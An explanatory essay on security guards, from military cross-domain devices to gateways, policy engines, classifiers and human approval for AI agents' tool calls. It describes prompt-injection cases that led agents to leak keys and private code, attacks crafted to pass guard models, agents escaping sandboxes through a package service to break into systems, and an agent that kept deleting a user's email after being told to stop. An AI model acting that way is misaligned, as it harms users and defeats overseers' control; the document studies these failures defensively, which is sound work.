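Don Good's group at the University of Texas reduced the guard to two operations, a filter and a transformation. Their Message Flow Modulator dropped some messages, applied the transformation to the rest and sent them on. The device is a guard if the transformation changes nothing, and an ordinary encryption machine if the filter passes everything and the transformation encrypts it. The group wrote the modulator in Gypsy and proved some of its properties. Proofs can establish that every message goes through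 the filter, but not that the filter's rules correctly identify secret messages.

### Mail guards and Radiant Mercury

SCOMP, a Honeywell minicomputer, had an extra hardware unit that checked transfers between its components without slowing the processor. Its designers verified most of the kernel's specification, although a few modules were too large for the proof tools. SCOMP later received the highest American security rating and became a base for mail guards, which typically passed email from a less classified network to a more classified one and blocked email going the other way.

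Other mail guards also released email downwards. The Secure Network Server Mail Guard compared the sender and recipient with a list of permitted addresses, checked the message's label, refused certain types of attachment and used digital signatures. A signature shows who vouched for a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether that person was right to vouch for it.

Radiant Mercury, a guard developed by Lockheed Martin and used mainly by the US Navy, connects classified networks to less classified ones. It works on formatted messages and can remove or change individual fields before releasing the rest. In January 2012, the US government's list of available cross-domain products had 28 entries. Heckman, Schell and Reed's *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* counts 19 of these as transfer devices, which move data between networks rather than just letting a user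 view several networks from one desk.

### One message through a guard

William Neugent of MITRE divides a transfer into four functions in his guidelines for specifying guards, published in the proceedings of the 1989 National Computer Security Conference. Review decides whether an item may leave, and release ensures that only the approved item leaves. Receipt brings it into the other domain without letting anything flow back, and acceptance protects the receiving system from it. Few guards do all four, so the computers at each end have to perform the remaining functions.

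Suppose a warship's crew orders spare parts from a supplier. The crew's computer is on a Secret network and the supplier's is on an unclassified one. The order is a form with a part number, a quantity, a delivery port and a space for remarks, and the crew has attached a drawing of the broken part. A present-day guard might process the order in the following steps.

The guard first receives the order and accepts it only if it comes from a permitted machine and names a permitted supplier. This check keeps out outsiders, but a hostile program on a permitted machine can pass it as easily as the crew can.

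The guard then ends the network connection. It extracts the order from the packets and discards the packets, whereas a simple firewall forwards those it approves. David Tutin of Glasswall, which sells file-cleaning software, calls this a protocol break and describes equipment that removes the old headers and builds new ones. The break stops attacks that use malformed packets and discards data hidden in the headers. It fails if the guard copies something, such as a file name or subject line, from the old connection into the new one without checking it.

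Next, a parser splits the order into its fields and the drawing into its parts. The parser is badly exposed to attack because it handles whatever the sender supplied before any other check has run. Everfox, a guard vendor, warns that a flaw in how a checker handles an invalid PDF could let an attacker take control of the checker. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, which draws on a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA, Bratus recommends describing each format completely, down to the bytes sent over the wire, and generating the parser automatically from that description. A parser can also fail without being taken over if the guard and the supplier's software interpret the same file differently, because the supplier then reads a different text from the one the guard checked.

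The guard now converts complicated formats into simple ones. It might redraw the PDF as a grid of pixels, which keeps only what was visible and removes any scripts, comments, earlier versions and text hidden behind an image. Documents can also contain other documents, so Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) lists recursive handling of embedded data as a requirement. After conversion, the supplier can no longer edit the drawing or take exact measurements from it. A secret chart in the corner of the page would survive, and a hostile program could still encode data in slight changes of colour.

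Once the order is in a simple form, the guard checks that its label is no higher than the supplier's network allows. It also compares the order with a schema, which lists the fields a valid order has and the values each may take. The quantity might have to be a whole number from 1 to 64, and the port one of 16 on a list. Neugent recommends checking the relationships between fields too, and warns against depending on the label alone. Checking against a schema stops malformed orders and data in the wrong place, but it can't detect that a permitted port reveals where the ship will be next week.

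Content rules check the remarks, and the most common rule is a list of forbidden words. A list containing the name of the ship's operation would stop a remark that used the name, but not "deliver to where we were last spring". Neugent describes two guards, without naming them, that used word lists. One, in operational use, had a list of forbidden words, and its owners switched it off after sensitive information got past it. The other searched for allowed words and blocked everything else, and its owners switched it off because it stopped too much legitimate material. The two cases show how hard it is to write a word list that is both safe and usable.

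The guard then rebuilds the order from the checked values. The original never crosses, so neither does anything the parser did not recognise. Builders lose this benefit if they let the guard copy parts it can't interpret, which is tempting when users complain about broken files.

A separate component releases the new order. Other software may have handled the order since the review, so Neugent recommends that the review step attach a checksum, a short number computed from the content, for the release step to verify. The checksum catches accidental changes, but he doubts that even an encrypted one would stop malicious software. Guidelines from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also call for a trustworthy person to review and authorise data from Secret and Top Secret systems before it is exported.

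Finally, the guard logs what it released and what it refused. The Australian guidelines advise quarantining failed items until someone has reviewed them. If someone later discovers a faulty rule, investigators can use the log to find out what leaked, though the log does not prevent the leak. The log is only useful if people read it, and Landwehr thought audit records were usually too long and boring for anyone to check properly.

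Each of these steps depends on its configuration. If an administrator puts the wrong supplier on the address list, the guard will send the order to the wrong company even when it is working correctly. Some guards also have a switch to bypass them in a wartime crisis, and Neugent wanted that switch very tightly controlled.

### Making every step unavoidable

Checks are useful only if nothing can get around them. If the parser in the example can write directly to the supplier's network, an attacker who exploits a flaw to take over the parser can bypass every later check. An assured pipeline prevents this by making each stage accept data only from the stage before it and pass data only to the stage after it.

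One way to build such a pipeline is type enforcement, a technique developed for a secure computer called LOCK. Each program runs in a named domain (here meaning a group of programs, not a network), each piece of data has a type, and a table in the operating system lists which domains may read and write which types. The parser may write data of the type "parsed". The checker may read "parsed" and is the only program that may write "checked", and the release program may read only "checked". A captured parser can produce any order, but the order still has to go through the checker. The table doesn't depend on classification levels such as Secret and Top Secret, and administrators set it, so the programs can't change it.

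Heckman and colleagues get the same result with Biba's integrity labels on GEMSOS, the operating system that gives each program a reading label and a writing label. In their guard, each stage adds to or preserves a set of integrity categories:

| Stage | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | High, {1} | High, {1, 2} |
| Downgrader | High, {1, 2} | Low, {1, 2} |
| Output manager | Low, {1, 2} | Low, {1, 2, 3} |

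Category 1 identifies the guard. Programs outside the guard don't have this category, so they can't tamper with a message inside it. The program that delivers messages to the low network takes them from a queue that requires all three categories. Only the output manager can put a message in that queue, and the only low-level messages it can collect come from the downgrader. Each program's span is also as small as its job allows. The downgrader is the only stage exempt from the secrecy rule, and only between these two levels, while the managers are exempt only from the integrity rule. Adding another stage, such as a virus scan, requires only more categories.

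Guard designers want filters to be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. A pipeline ensures that filters are always invoked and can't be bypassed, but a filter can run and still give the wrong answer, so designers also want redundancy and independence. Redundancy means more than one filter examines the same item, and independence means the filters don't share the same weaknesses. Two image filters built on the same software library, for instance, will both miss whatever the library misreads.

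Suppose each of two filters misses one bad message in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000, but if they share a flaw, both may miss close to one in 100. Attackers will look for messages that get past both. Two filters can also block more good messages than one. If each wrongly blocks 2%, the pair can block almost 4%.

### Published lists of a guard's functions

The American standards institute NIST publishes a catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, last updated August 2025). The catalogue's control AC-4 covers the flow of information within and between systems. According to NIST's explanation, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, enhancements 3 to 32 of this control mainly concern cross-domain products, and ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities. The enhancement names below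 come from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Cybersecurity Control Standards*.

| Part of the guard | Enhancements of AC-4 |
|---|---|
| Receiving | (17) Domain authentication |
| Converting and rebuilding | (24) Internal normalized format; (25) Data sanitization |
| Checking labels | (19) Validation of metadata |
| Applying content rules | (15) Detection of unsanctioned information; (23) Modify non-releasable information |
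| Releasing | (31) Failed content transfer prevention |
| Logging | (26) Audit filtering actions |
| Arranging the filters | (27) Redundant/independent filtering mechanisms; (28) Linear filter pipelines; (30) Filter mechanisms using multiple processes |

The last row covers the four filter properties. NIST explains in enhancement 28, which CSC-ESA reproduces, that a linear pipeline makes filters non-bypassable and always invoked. Arranging filters for one type of data in parallel generally creates ways for an item to miss a filter.

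Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a shorter list as a pattern for importing data from a source that might send malware. In the spare-parts example, the pattern would apply to the supplier's invoice on its way up to the ship. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises three steps: software turns the complicated file into a simple one, a checker verifies the simple file's structure and meaning, and the receiving system is prevented from running any active code, such as macros.

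Dividing the work this way keeps the most important component, the checker, small. Converting a PDF takes a lot of code, and a hostile invoice might well take over the converter. But the converter's output still has to pass the checker, which handles only the simple format. The checker can be small enough to build in hardware, as Everfox and Glasswall do. A companion pattern for exports addresses the opposite danger, which the NCSC describes as "accidentally releasing more than intended".

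The NCSC has since moved away from treating the guard as a single device. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain technology as an approach to managing the risks in an organisation's data flows. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC still describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, but is replacing its import and export patterns with new ones. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) adds that six design principles now replace the older set for new systems. The functions have changed less than the advice on where to put them. An organisation can spread them over several machines, provided data cannot skip any.

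### Why fixed formats pass more easily than free text

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) puts fixed-format messages between government and military systems first in its list of typical uses for a cross-domain solution. The crew's order shows why they suit a guard so well. If there are 4,096 parts, 64 possible quantities and 16 ports, the form without its remarks has

2¹² × 2⁶ × 2⁴ = 2²²

possible versions, so a hostile program that filled it in could convey at most 22 bits. A remark of 200 characters, each chosen from an alphabet of 64, could carry 1,200 bits, which is enough for a short secret message.

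Fixed formats also let people make the hard decisions in advance. A security officer can go through the 16 ports and remove any that would reveal too much, and the guard then only has to compare each order with the list. Nobody can review every possible remark in advance, so the guard would have to work out what readers could learn from each one it receives, including readers who already know other things about the ship. Neugent considered automated review appropriate only where the structure and content of the data reliably determine whether it may leave.

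The same reasoning applies when an AI system produces the message. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* gives the example of an AI that sends settings to a factory. If the AI orders a drum heated to 352 °C, the checker must determine whether that temperature is safe for that drum. A schema check is enough if the AI can only request a percentage of the permitted temperature range, because every valid request is then safe. Waterfall concedes that most factories must use whatever message formats their suppliers provide.

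Data in a fixed format can still contain sensitive values. Neugent mentions that the classification of telemetry, the measurements a vehicle or weapon sends back, may depend on its source rather than its contents. Harmless items can also become secret when combined. On one project, a careful study of such combinations quadrupled the amount of data that the guard could not release.

### The public record of failures

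The agencies that use guards seldom publish their security incidents, so the lack of reported leaks is only weak evidence that guards work. In an unusually frank 1989 paper, Neugent reports that, besides the two word-scanning guards, at least four major efforts to produce guards for the military failed, in that nobody ever used the guards in operations. Some builders aimed for the highest security rating and ended up with guards that were complex, expensive and hard to change. Other guards needed extra workstations or substantial changes to the systems they connected. Neugent attributed these problems to a lack of clear policy on what a guard should do, which led some projects to attempt too much and others too little.

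Several of the guards that did enter service were so awkward to use that people tolerated them only reluctantly. Others were operated so carelessly that the data they were meant to protect was put at risk.

Heckman and colleagues criticise a later generation of guards on different grounds, arguing that most of the transfer devices on the 2012 list ran on ordinary operating systems, which a skilled attacker could subvert before the guard was even delivered. One well-known guard, ISSE, ran on Trusted Solaris, which Bell had called "inadequate to counter any focused attack". Another ran on Red Hat Linux with SELinux, an add-on that the National Security Agency itself described as a demonstration. FORSCOM GUARD had the same difficulty, since its filters also ran on standard Unix. Heckman and colleagues were promoting their own rival guard, and they report no break-in through any of the products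 they criticise.

Neugent considered guards a last resort. He advised designers to check first whether the two systems could run at the same level, and to use a guard only if they could not.

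## Guards placed on an agent's tool calls

Neugent's advice to run both systems at one level doesn't help someone whose agent must read private files and write to outsiders. But an agent is easier to guard than a network in one respect, because software outside the model carries out each tool call. A guard between the model and that software can check every request before the software carries it out and every result before the model reads it.

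A guard on tool calls works as a reference monitor only if every call passes through it and the model cannot alter it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly ran a simple network test command without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak passwords and keys from the developer's machine.

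### A gateway for the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a host program connects to servers that offer tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a server has no field for declaring the level of data it is cleared to handle. A Bell-LaPadula check would therefore have no labels to compare. The host can confirm that it has reached the right address, but not that it may send confidential data there.

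*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a system designed at Brown University that adds the missing labels at a gateway. The user replaces the servers' addresses in the host's settings with the gateway's address, so that all calls go through it. Each tool has one label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to, and each label is either high or low. A tool may also have a list of the network addresses, files and programs it needs. The tool's developer or the company's administrator has to write these labels by hand. The gateway keeps a level for the whole session, setting it at the first call and updating it on later calls.

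Ntousakis used as an example the 2025 GitHub attack, in which a stranger's issue led an agent to publish private code. With the gateway in place, the agent first lists the issues in a public repository, so the gateway marks the session as public. The model then reads the malicious issue and requests a file from a private repository. The gateway blocks the request because a public session may not read private data.

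A high-water mark would have allowed that read, raised the session's label and blocked only the later write to the public repository. SAMOS blocks the read itself, which keeps private code out of a context that already contains a stranger's text. It would also stop a developer from having the agent use a private file to fix a public bug.

GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories, so no single label fits it. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the repository's status along with the file or having the developer split the tool in two. With the first remedy, the gateway would have to hold the file back until it had checked the status. The GitHub case is the only test of SAMOS, and Ntousakis did not measure how many ordinary tasks the gateway would block.

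Other designs use finer labels. *SafeFlow* (2026) has seven by default, including separate ones for reading credentials, sending data outside and destructive writes. A model may cite evidence about a label but may not remove one. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, label every agent, tool and database and track how data moves between them. No attack in their benchmarks succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, they assume that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to, and in the PixelLeak case the agent overstepped without such a prompt.

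### Rules about names and arguments

A guard can also check what a call contains. Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, does this with short rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, the values that the model fills in. In simplified form, a policy might contain:

```
allow   send_email   when to == "orders@supplier.example"
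                      and attachments.length == 0
allow   pay_invoice  when amount <= 500
forbid  delete_file  when true
```

When the model requests a call, Progent finds the rules for that tool and checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules. If none applies, it blocks the call. By default, the model receives an error message explaining why, so it can try another way to finish the task.

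A company can set general rules that nothing later overrides. Because nobody could write rules for every possible request, a language model writes the rest for each task. It sees the user's request and the list of tools, but nothing yet from outside. If a tool's result changes what the task needs, the model may propose a new policy. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

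*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A new policy takes effect at once if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes expanding the agent's permissions to include reading mail and posting. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name, and the solver accepts the change. If one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent would need a further expansion to obey it. CaMeL has trouble with such open requests because it fixes the plan before reading any data. Progent can follow them if someone approves the right expansions.

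The solver compares only the size of the permission. Suppose the policy allows posts to anyone, and a hostile message leads the model to treat Eve's Slack name as the user's. Limiting posts to Eve would still count as a narrowing. Eve gains no new permission, but the policy no longer lets the agent post to the right person.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o in most of their tests, both as the agent and to write the policies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for FIDES and CaMeL.

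| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

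The 1.0% and 3.9% figures come from tests that approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. They therefore don't test the solver's guarantee, and mainly measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, while automatic updates rely on a language model to ignore hostile instructions in tool outputs. Having a person review expansions removes that reliance, and only 6% of updates were expansions. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different hotel, because booking a hotel was part of the task and no rule about calls could distinguish the two bookings.

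### One email through both guards

Suppose a purchasing officer's agent has read a supplier's emails, an order and an internal file on rival suppliers. It has summarised a late delivery, and the officer tells it to "email this summary to the supplier". One sentence of the summary reads, "We can wait until March, because our other source covers the gap." The supplier did not know that there was another source and could use the fact in the next price negotiation. The model requests this call:

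```
send_email(to="orders@supplier.example",
           body="...We can wait until March, because...",
           attachments=[])
```

SAMOS would compare labels. The tool that opened the internal file reads high data, and the email tool writes to a low destination. Ntousakis gives an example policy that lets confidential data flow to a less confidential tool only if that tool can reach neither files nor the network. The email tool needs the network, so the gateway would block the message. It would do so even if the officer deleted the sentence about the other source, because the label depends on what the session has read.

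Progent would allow the call under the rules above because the address matches and there are no attachments. It would block the email if injected text changed the address or attached the internal file, but the rule places no condition on the body, so the sentence is sent with the rest of the email.

Rules on arguments are exact about some parts of a call and of little use for others:

| Part of the call | What a rule can decide exactly | What it leaves open |
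|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Whether the address or its domain is on a list | Whether the list is right, and who else reads that mailbox |
| Attachment | Number, file type and label | What a reader could learn from it |
| Payment | Whether the amount is under a limit | Whether the company owes the money |
| Body | Length, and whether it contains certain words | Whether a paragraph reveals a secret |

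The officer's company could replace the body with a form containing an order number, a new delivery date and one of eight standard reasons. The guard could then check every field, as with the ship's order for spare parts, but the agent could no longer explain anything unusual.

Even an exact check is useful only if the call's arguments indicate what the call does. Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, and a rule about where on the screen an agent may click does little to restrict what the click does. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe ceLLMate, which checks the browser's messages to the website instead. It can recognise a message that posts a comment, whichever clicks produced it.

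### Guards that judge meaning

If the supplier needs an explanation in ordinary prose, the guard has to assess what the prose means. One option is a second language model that checks the outgoing email against a policy such as "do not tell suppliers about their rivals". Another is a classifier, a model trained on examples to flag a particular kind of text. Injection classifiers, for example, look for hidden instructions in what an agent reads. Developers use classifiers on an agent's input, on its output and on the model's internal activity, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

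A guard that uses a second model can catch paraphrases that a list of forbidden words would miss. Even if the list contained the rival's name, it would let "our other source" through, while the model could detect what the phrase reveals. The model still needs the right background. It could not detect that "deliver to where we were last spring" reveals a port unless it had been given data on where the ship had been.

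An injection classifier has to read hostile text to judge it, and an attacker can write that text with the classifier in mind. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that this applies to any learned filter that distinguishes instructions from data by content alone, because an attacker can imitate whatever features the filter relies on. Their theorem states only that some text will get through with a probability above zero. It does not give that probability or the work an attacker would need to find such text, and a company choosing a filter needs to know both.

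Adding a second model gives less protection than one would expect from the separate error rates, because two language models trained on similar text may well fail on the same messages, like two image filters built on the same software library. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also cites work in which attackers got past both a model and its guard by combining two pieces of text, one written to defeat each.

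A developer can reduce this overlap by giving the guard less to read. In Progent, the model that decides whether a policy needs updating receives the user's request and the tool call, but not what the tool returned. Similarly, a second model could check the officer's email without receiving the supplier's messages. An attacker could then reach the second model only through words that the first model copied into the email.

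### Attack rates in system cards

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and several now report how often prompt injection succeeds. The tests differ, so this table is not a ranking of the companies.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
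| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th; 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions (August 2026) | Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results | 2.94% to 3.77% |

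The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the second from VentureBeat. Digital Applied (2026) took the Fable 5 figure from that model's card, which gives 2.09% for Opus 4.8 on the same test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports both Opus 5 results, and 5.5% for Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* supplies the last row and cautions that the percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach in use. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the table does not cover its newest model.

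Resistance depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 often failed when operating a screen, but without any safeguards it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three versions in the last row, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the user, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. A company should therefore look for the figure that matches its own use.

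The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had succeeded independently with a probability of 4.7%, then

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

of targets would have fallen within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, so some targets resisted nearly everything while others gave way quickly. An attacker with a single target may therefore fail however often they try. One who sends the same email to 1,000 companies needs only the weak ones. At a success rate of 3%, about 30 of their agents would obey.

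### When attackers adapt

Tests with fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, because its designers can tune it until every attack fails. In 2025, researchers broke 12 published defences by adjusting their attacks to each one. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, three injection detectors missed many attacks and raised many false alarms even though the attacks were not adjusted to them. Shi and colleagues think the detectors may work well on text like their training data but do not generalise to the benchmark.

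Separating tools does not help much if a language model still decides which to use. IsolateGPT gives each app its own isolated model, but a central model reads what the apps return and chooses which one runs next. *ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, showed that a malicious app could use its output to disrupt a task or take control of the central model. The system proposed in the paper writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, fills in specific apps, and checks the whole plan against information-flow rules before anything runs. It stopped these attacks and all those in two standard benchmarks, and completed more than 80% of tasks in a separate test of usefulness.

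Shi and colleagues also attacked the model that updates Progent's policies, including with text that told it to permit the attacker's tools. Even when every policy expansion was approved automatically, these attempts raised the attack success rate only slightly. The test used three methods, one of them an automated search, and was much lighter than the one the 12 defences faced. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, the large AI companies and two government institutes, studied indirect injection through a large public competition. Progent has no published results from a comparable competition.

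### Whether models share what suits the setting

Nobody attacked the agent, so resisting strangers' instructions would not have kept the second source out of the officer's email. The model had to judge what a supplier should know. Researchers test this ability using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, including norms about who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what terms. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, a difference that a security level such as Confidential does not capture.

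In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) gave models increasingly difficult situations. In the hardest, a meeting transcript mixed a secret with ordinary business, and the model had to write notes for people who should not learn the secret. In situations where people would not have revealed private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) tested models' actions as well as their answers. It turned privacy norms into short stories, and then into records of an agent that had already read the private material and had one message left to write. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing a particular item would be acceptable. Since a model can identify a privacy norm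 and still break it during a task, a second model that only judges whether sharing is acceptable may be a useful guard.

These models are old, but greater capability alone may not have fixed the problem, since more capable models leaked more in the recent workplace research that LeadDev reported.

In AirGapAgent, a design by Bagdasarian and colleagues (2024), before the conversation starts, one model sees the user's data and the task and selects what the task needs. A second model talks to the outside party and sees only that selection. In their tests, a single manipulative message reduced the share of user data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97%. The attacker could not extract data that the second model did not have. But the design depends on the first model choosing well, and it does not prevent harmful actions that need no private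 data.

### Fixed rules and trained judgement

Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, hold that an agent needs fixed boundaries outside the model before anyone uses it for important scientific work. If an ordinary program checks every call, the model may propose a forbidden action, but no wording can get it carried out. Christodorescu and colleagues argue against using a model as the guard because a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which an attacker can exploit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people can read fixed rules, analyse them in advance, and tighten them without reopening a hole they have already closed, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

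Frontier Model Forum gives the main reason for not relying on fixed controls alone, which is that they may reduce an agent's usefulness too much. CaMeL's policies, for example, made it fail most of its tasks on one part of AgentDojo. Training reduces usefulness far less and is improving quickly. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and a month later Opus 5 had no failures in its browsing test. For an agent that summarises web pages for a reader who can check them, a small residual risk may well be acceptable. However, the Forum does not want developers to rely on detection alone, and recommends tool limits that no text in the context can override.

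The two positions are closest on what to build, since Bhattarai and Vu also regard their boundaries as only one layer. They guarantee only that forbidden actions will not run. The officer was allowed to email the supplier, so the guarantee holds even when the message reveals the other source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal rules can't express an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data", and that nobody can yet reliably translate such instructions into rules. A trained model is the only automatic check available for the email's content. For the address, a rule takes less compute than a classifier and persuasive text can't change its result, so there is little reason to use a model.

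Fixed rules are also better for payments and deletions, because a defence that lets through an average of 2% or 3% of attacks is poor protection when one successful attack can empty an account. Trained defences are easier to justify where errors are easy to reverse and attackers gain little from each one.

Fixed boundaries can also fail if the software around them is too permissive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on security tests in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. They could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and they used it to communicate with each other and send requests to the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at OpenAI, with no outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete checking, since the rules blocked the agents'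 own connections but not those the package service made for them.

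## People who approve a release

Neither an address list nor a schema could have shown the purchasing officer's company that one sentence of an email gave away its second source. The builders of early guards left such judgements to people, and NIST still lists human review among its controls on information flow.

ACCAT GUARD had operators who checked requests and cleaned replies, and FORSCOM GUARD had a single operator. All of them screened other people's traffic. The military message system SIGMA instead prompted its ordinary users to approve their own releases.

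### SIGMA and the Military Message Experiment

From 1977 to 1979, operations staff at the US Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii used a system called SIGMA to draft, file and send military messages. This trial, the Military Message Experiment, tested whether such a system was useful and whether staff could work under multilevel security rules. SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system but behaved toward its users as if a small, verified security kernel were enforcing the rules underneath.

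One trusted process could move information to a lower level, and the user had to press a confirmation key each time a program was about to use it. *Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) gives two reasons for the key. Programs like SIGMA had around half a million instructions, too many to verify, and the key ensured that no downgrade happened without the user's knowledge. It also limited how much a hostile program could leak, even when the user didn't understand the question, because each release needed another key press.

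The first reason did not hold in practice. Landwehr records that most users confirmed every operation "without understanding or thinking about the implications". In interviews, Wilson and colleagues found that few users understood what the keys were for and that many thought them an unnecessary bother. The researchers attributed this to staff turnover, which had replaced the users with the best security training, and to a workplace where everyone was cleared to Top Secret. The users also trusted the computer completely to protect classified material.

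The same people objected much less to a slower check. When they took text out of a message to downgrade it, they had to verify that it contained nothing too secret, and only a few complained. They had chosen to downgrade that text and could see it, whereas the confirmation key concerned a transfer between two programs they knew nothing about. Wilson and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes people caught with either check.

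### A trusted path to the reviewer

A reviewer can judge only what the screen shows. STIG Viewer's *SC-11 Trusted Path* reproduces NIST's description of a trusted path as a direct channel between a user and a system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can open the channel, and it protects the user's answer from modification. SIGMA simulated a trusted path with function keys and with lights that showed the on-screen text's classification, so that other software in the terminal could not misstate that classification.

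For an agent, this means the guard on tool calls, not the model, must produce the approval prompt and receive the answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Her instruction was only more text in the context, and the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The guard must also wait for the answer, which Notion's software failed to do when it let the browser request an outside image before the user had replied.

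Showing the exact call is necessary but often not enough. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports that paper examines. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both.

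If the agent explains its request in plain English, the explanation comes from the component that the reviewer is supposed to be checking. If hidden text in a supplier's email leads the purchasing agent to attach the file on rival suppliers, it can also lead the agent to describe the call as "send delivery update". The explanation can also mislead the reviewer when there is no attacker. An agent that fails to identify mentioning the second source as a risk would leave it out of a list of risks.

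Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's automatic reviewer does not receive the agent's own messages, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. An agent could persuade a human approver in the same way. A safer approval prompt would use ordinary code to display the recipient, the full text and the attachments with their labels, and would mark any explanation from the agent as unverified.

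### Hidden content, second approvers and accountability

Neugent wanted reviewers to have access to everything being released, including the control data around a message, though a program could check the control data. Where the threat justified it, he wanted the display to replace each nonprintable character with a visible symbol. He thought reviewers of a large file should at least look at its beginning and end, where stray data might be attached. He cited a military policy that required a random sample of at least 10% of a disk or tape, including the area beyond the marked end of the file. A 10% sample would include a secret stored in a single location only about one time in ten.

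An agent's guard should show the reviewer any white text on a white background, HTML comments in an email, and the contents of any script a command will run. It should refuse to release content that a person can see but can't interpret, such as a web address ending in 200 characters of encoded data, because the reviewer has no basis for approving it.

Neugent also separated the people who prepare data from those who authorise its release, and required two different people whenever someone had altered the data to lower its classification. NIST calls this dual authorization. In guidance reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder and warns about cases that need an immediate response. When an agent prepares an action and its user approves it, the approver is the person who set the task and wants it finished. A large payment or a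 release of client files therefore needs approval from a colleague who has no stake in finishing the task.

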